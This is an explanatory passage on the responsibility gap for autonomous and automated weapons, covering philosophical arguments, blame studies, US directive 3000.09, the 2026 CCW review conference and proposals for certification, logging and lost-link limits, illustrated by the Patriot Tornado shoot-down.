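Some philosophers think that with certain machines, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. The argument has four steps:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, that it might happen, and had enough control to prevent it.
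2. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns can do things that neither its makers nor its users could have predicted or prevented.
3. The machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
4. So when such a machine causes a harm of this kind, nobody deserves the blame.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007), adding that fighting justly requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow argues that it is unfair to blame programmers who warned users that the machine was unpredictable, since the users chose to accept the risk. It is also unfair to blame a commanding officer for a choice that no order determined, and meaningless to punish the machine, because it can't suffer. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong, and compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' full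 control but are not fully responsible for what they do.

The Tornado case does not fit Matthias's claim about learning. Patriot followed fixed rules, its errors had appeared in tests, and engineers could have narrowed the criteria. The conditions of knowledge and control were both met before the war, but by different people. This was an organisational failure that a memo from the testers to the trainers might have fixed. A machine-learning system that misreads a snowy field after months of dry ones is closer to what Matthias had in mind.

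The usual reply to the argument is that the commander is responsible. A commander who deploys a machine known to make unpredictable errors knows the risk and chooses whether to take it, even if no particular error can be predicted. Much the same is true of artillery, where nobody can predict which shell will fall short. Suppose a turret mistakes one friendly drone in 100 for an enemy, the invented rate used for the breaching trials. The chance of at least one mistake among 100 friendly drones is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so a commander who knew the rate and still deployed the turret could hardly call a mistake unforeseeable.

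This reply works only if the commander knows the rate and knows that it applies to the conditions at hand. Patriot's test results never reached its users. A commander can't properly accept a risk they were never told about, so the developer or tester who failed to pass it on has to answer for that part. A commander who does take a reckless risk is to blame for taking it, not for exactly what the machine did, and that blame is usually less than the blame for a deliberate killing.

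In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject Sparrow's moral claim. They compare an autonomous weapon to other engineered products, for which society agrees on a tolerable failure rate. If the authorities set a fair tolerance, the makers meet it and the users keep to the permitted conditions, a death within the tolerance can be nobody's fault and still not be an injustice. If a death falls outside the tolerance, someone among them has failed and should answer for it.

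Whether a tolerance for error is fair depends heavily on who bears the risk. Coalition aircrews had some reason to accept a small risk from Patriot because it protected their bases from missiles, but a family living beside a target gains nothing from the drone overhead. The comparison also requires a specified tolerance, and nobody seems to have told Patriot's crews or the aircrews what error rate its designers considered acceptable.

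### How a bad link affects knowledge, control and the record

The attack drone in the jamming example flew on for 25 seconds after losing its control link. An operator left with only the video can see what is happening but cannot control the drone, while one left with only the command link can control it but cannot see what it is about to hit. Neither can fairly take full blame for hitting an ambulance that arrived ten seconds before the strike.

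When the link fails, responsibility moves back to the last moment when somebody could still make an informed decision. The operator can answer for what was visible before the link failed, and the commander for launching in an area where it was likely to fail. A commander in Ukraine can expect to lose contact with a drone near its target. The Patriot battery's missing link was also known before the engagement. Its absence is a good excuse for the crew but a weak one for whoever decided that the battery should operate without it.

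The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. No one can monitor or correct the jammed drone during its last 25 seconds, so it does not meet this definition for that time, even if it works perfectly and hits the right target.

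The same link can also make the evidence misleading. Suppose the tracked robot detects a gunman and sends a warning, but the message never reaches the squad leader's handset. The robot's log shows that it sent the warning at 14:01, and the squad went in at 14:03. An investigator with only that log would conclude that the squad leader had ignored the warning. To judge the squad leader fairly, the investigator also needs a record of what the handset received and displayed, with both clocks synchronized.

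The published accounts of the Tornado shoot-down disagree on how long the Patriot crew had to decide, which affects how much anyone can blame them for not waiting. A time-stamped record of what appeared on the display would settle how long they had.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish worries that too much blame falls on the operator of an automated system. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to take over with contradictory readings. Much of the discussion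 afterwards was about the pilots' errors.

In a later example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. US accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, that the software had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and supervised its drivers too little. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had a duty to watch the road and could have braked, so this is not purely a case of blame without control. Still, only the driver was held criminally responsible, and the driver's job was the kind of long, uneventful monitoring that Hawley thinks people can't do reliably.

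Central Command's finding, by contrast, protected the people nearest the error. Unlike a safety driver looking at a phone, the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. But a standard based on following procedure protects operators most when they agree with the machine. If the crew had held their fire against a real anti-radiation missile and lost their radar, they would have had to explain why they had ignored both the display and their training. An operator who thinks about a future inquiry therefore has a reason to approve whatever the system recommends.

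Official statements still assign responsibility to the operator first. In 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software. Excluding the software is reasonable, but the statement also leaves out the people who wrote, tested and bought it, who are most likely to know its limits.

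In *Who Should I Blame?* (2006), Kim and Hinds studied how people divide blame by having participants work with a delivery robot in a laboratory. They varied how much the robot did by itself and whether it explained its behaviour. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave it more of the credit and blame, and gave themselves and one another less. When the robot explained itself, participants blamed one another less but did not blame the robot less. Explanations may therefore protect teammates from unfair blame, a benefit the Army's transparency experiments did not measure.

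People can also blame a machine that has wronged them personally. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (Kahn and colleagues, 2012), a robot wrongly denied 40 students a $20 prize. In interviews, 65 per cent held the robot accountable to some degree, more than they would a vending machine but less than they would a person.

When a person and a machine share control, people seem to blame the person more. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants judged crashes that a human driver and an automated one could each have prevented. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both did, they blamed the machine less. This supports Elish's argument in cases where the person had a real chance to step in, but it doesn't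 show that people would blame an operator whose link had failed.

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a choice between launching a strike on a terrorist compound, which put a child at risk, and cancelling it, which risked a terrorist attack. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone made the decision. More than 80 per cent of the participants included in the comparison thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding, but they blamed people and machines differently for the same decisions. The paper attributes this difference to the chain of command, which can justify a pilot's actions but seemed to participants less relevant to a machine's. Only 72 per cent of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally, and 51 per cent the drone, so the comparison leaves out many people who find it absurd to blame a machine at all.

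Moshkina and Arkin's *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007) surveyed 430 people online, including military personnel, roboticists and policymakers. Respondents considered the soldier most responsible for mistakes by a robot under the soldier's direct control. As the robot became more independent, they blamed the soldier less and the robot and its designer more, although they still blamed the robot least. This suggests that people adjust blame according to who had control when they are told who had it.

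After a real accident, the public first learns who fired, and may learn about the test reports years later or never. An experiment could give every participant the same account of the Tornado shoot-down but tell only half of them about the earlier misclassifications. If that half blamed the crew less and the developers more, it would suggest that operators take blame for other people's decisions partly because those decisions are harder to see.

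### The rules in force

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive, but nothing in its policy section is that strict.

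The directive does address knowledge and control. The weapon's displays must be easy for trained operators to understand and give transparent feedback on the system's status. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the weapon's technology and data sources. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

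New autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree each time, and at least four officials approve a weapon across the two reviews. But the exemptions are broad. The Edda turret at Fort Bragg, which fires only when a person authorises the shot, would normally count as semi-autonomous and not need this approval. If the Army let it shoot at any drone that approached in the next five minutes, it could fall under a separate exemption for supervised weapons that defend autonomous vehicles against materiel targets. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify under another exemption, for defending installations against sudden or massed attacks, so the senior review would not have covered the kind of weapon that shot down the Tornado. Exempt weapons must still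 be tested, and officials must document why they are exempt.

The directive, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover unarmed machines. The tracked robot would fall outside it even if the robot's report of "no persons found" got half a squad killed.

The label "semi-autonomous" also depends on how the military intends a weapon to function, so a machine that could choose its own targets may avoid review if policy forbids that use. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions because people involved in the debate can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already criticised the directive for ambiguous key terms and for allowing waivers of the senior review. Outsiders can't check how the review works. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons,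 the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular system.

In June 2026 the White House ordered the directive updated within 90 days and reviewed every year thereafter. The deadline passed in early September, and as of early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego's office released a letter asking how a quick rewrite would protect American troops, allied militaries and civilians, and warning against shorter testing. The concern for allies is warranted, since the Tornado's crew were British.

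The White House memorandum says commanders and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable", and the Council on Foreign Relations welcomes this for assigning accountability to those who already have authority. But the passage concerns free speech, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, and does not specify who is accountable when a weapon hits the wrong target.

Criminal law covers even less of the problem. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under the commander's effective control, if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps. This doctrine, called command responsibility, requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit one. A commander can also be directly guilty, for example by ordering an attack on civilians, but an honest mistake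 about an allied jet is not normally a war crime. American military law punishes dereliction of duty, including through negligence, which comes closer to what went wrong in 2003, but prosecutors would still have to pick one officer's omission out of many.

According to The Cove, Australia's coalition partners word their policies on the required human role in three different ways, though all three are based on the same law. A joint force would need to agree on whose wording applies in shared airspace before, for example, an American battery and a British squadron operate there.

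A state can answer for an error without anyone identifying a guilty person, because international law attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. In a 1996 settlement with Iran, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families, without admitting legal liability. American courts had already dismissed some families' suit against the government and the companies that built the ship's weapon system.

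US law protects military contractors more broadly. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor can usually avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. The last condition gives developers a good reason to report faults to the Pentagon, but it doesn't encourage anyone to pass them on to the crew in the van.

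### The November 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, the members instead gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to work on an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

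In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours binding rules, describes how the wording changed during the last night of the talks. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed, so the experts are now to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

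Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. They and their supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. Three days earlier, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), it had appealed to states to preserve meaningful human control.

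The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons and that the experts must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", given that nothing stronger could win consensus.

Russia is right that the existing rules apply. An attacker must already distinguish soldiers from civilians, with or without a machine. But those rules don't settle how much a commander must know about a machine, or how long it may act out of contact, for its use to count as proper care. A treaty could set both requirements, making it harder for a commander who fell short to plead ignorance. It would do little for the Tornado's crew, because the laws of war mainly protect civilians, prisoners, the wounded and the enemy from unlawful attack. Allies'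 own rules would still govern mistakes between them.

### Certificates, logs and rules for a lost link

Several proposals in Congress would address the knowledge condition more directly. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would write the directive's review into law, set testing criteria, and require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control. It would also require records of the data and logic used to select each target. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. Congress had not finished the bill by early December. A December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), lists a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons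 against small drones.

Certification before purchase would require someone to state what a system can do before soldiers depend on it, but it is hard to show that errors are rare. To have 95 per cent confidence that a system mislabels fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 friendly flights without an error, nearly three-quarters of the number that coalition aircraft flew in the whole 2003 campaign. Testers could replay recorded tracks through the software much more cheaply, but the recordings would have to resemble conditions in the next war. Liang notes that the Pentagon also proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational testing office, which would oversee much of this work.

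A certificate would be most useful if it listed the conditions it covers. One for Patriot might have approved its ballistic missile labels but stated that nobody had shown its anti-radiation missile label to be safe among friendly jets. The directive requires a new senior review when a change, such as a software update, takes a weapon outside what officials approved. But somebody has to decide when that has happened, and engineers who update a drone every week will be tempted to call each change minor.

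The Senate committee also wanted a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to the House Armed Services Committee, a subcommittee's draft included an incident reporting programme. The repository should include Patriot's mistaken engagements in exercises and the false missiles on screens in Jordan. The people who saw those incidents already knew about them, but the repository would have helped the crew in Kuwait only if someone had been responsible for turning its entries into warnings for units in the field.

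A slow link limits how much of an event log a machine can send. A record of the time, position, target label, confidence, software version and current settings could fit into 40 bytes, or 320 bits, which takes 0.03 seconds to send over the 10-kilobit link. The picture the label is based on takes 80 seconds. A machine that is expected to return can store the picture and send only the short record. An attack drone will destroy its log, so it needs to send the record before it loses contact, and the record of anything the software decides in the final 25 seconds may be lost unless another drone is watching.

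Logs can lead to unfair blame as well as prevent it, because they record button presses better than the pressure an operator was under. An entry that reads "operator approved, 2.8 seconds" makes the operator look careless unless the log also shows that the system allowed only three seconds. The log should therefore include what the operator saw, how old that information was and what would have happened if they had done nothing. The wording of the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* moved slightly in the operator's favour between 2012 and 2023, when "traceable" feedback on a system's status became "transparent" feedback, though an investigator would want it to be both.

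Another proposal is to make a named person responsible for each important setting. For the Patriot battery, one officer would own the classification criteria, another the loading of identification codes and another the choice of firing mode. Each would have to know the setting's risks, tell the people affected and approve any change. After the accident, investigators would have known whom to ask about the missing Mode 1 codes. The Cove's article includes five draft procedures for individual units, and some of these officers should be named at that level. But naming an officer without giving them authority only creates a more senior crumple zone. The officer needs the test results and the power to refuse to put the system into use. A battery commander under orders to defend an air base may not have that power.

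Limiting what a machine may do after it loses contact would reduce the behaviour that nobody can see or correct. Under the 2012 directive, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The policy section of the 2023 version has only a broader requirement that a weapon stop or request operator input when it can't complete an engagement as intended, but a weapon whose communications are jammed can't reach its operator.

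A time limit would be simpler to check. A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and may act alone for 25 seconds can reach any point within 500 metres, an area of about 0.79 square kilometres. A 10-second limit reduces this to 200 metres and 0.13 square kilometres. A commander could reasonably claim to know what is in the smaller area. But the enemy would soon learn to jam earlier, and some attacks that would otherwise have succeeded would fail.

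Pausing when the link fails can be the most dangerous choice for a weapon that defends a base against missiles, because the missiles keep coming. The commander might let the weapon continue on its own against ballistic missiles, which Patriot labelled well, and require a person on the spot to approve everything else. A crew cut off from headquarters, as the one in Kuwait was, could still follow that rule, but they would need to have practised it and to know which labels on their screen were reliable.
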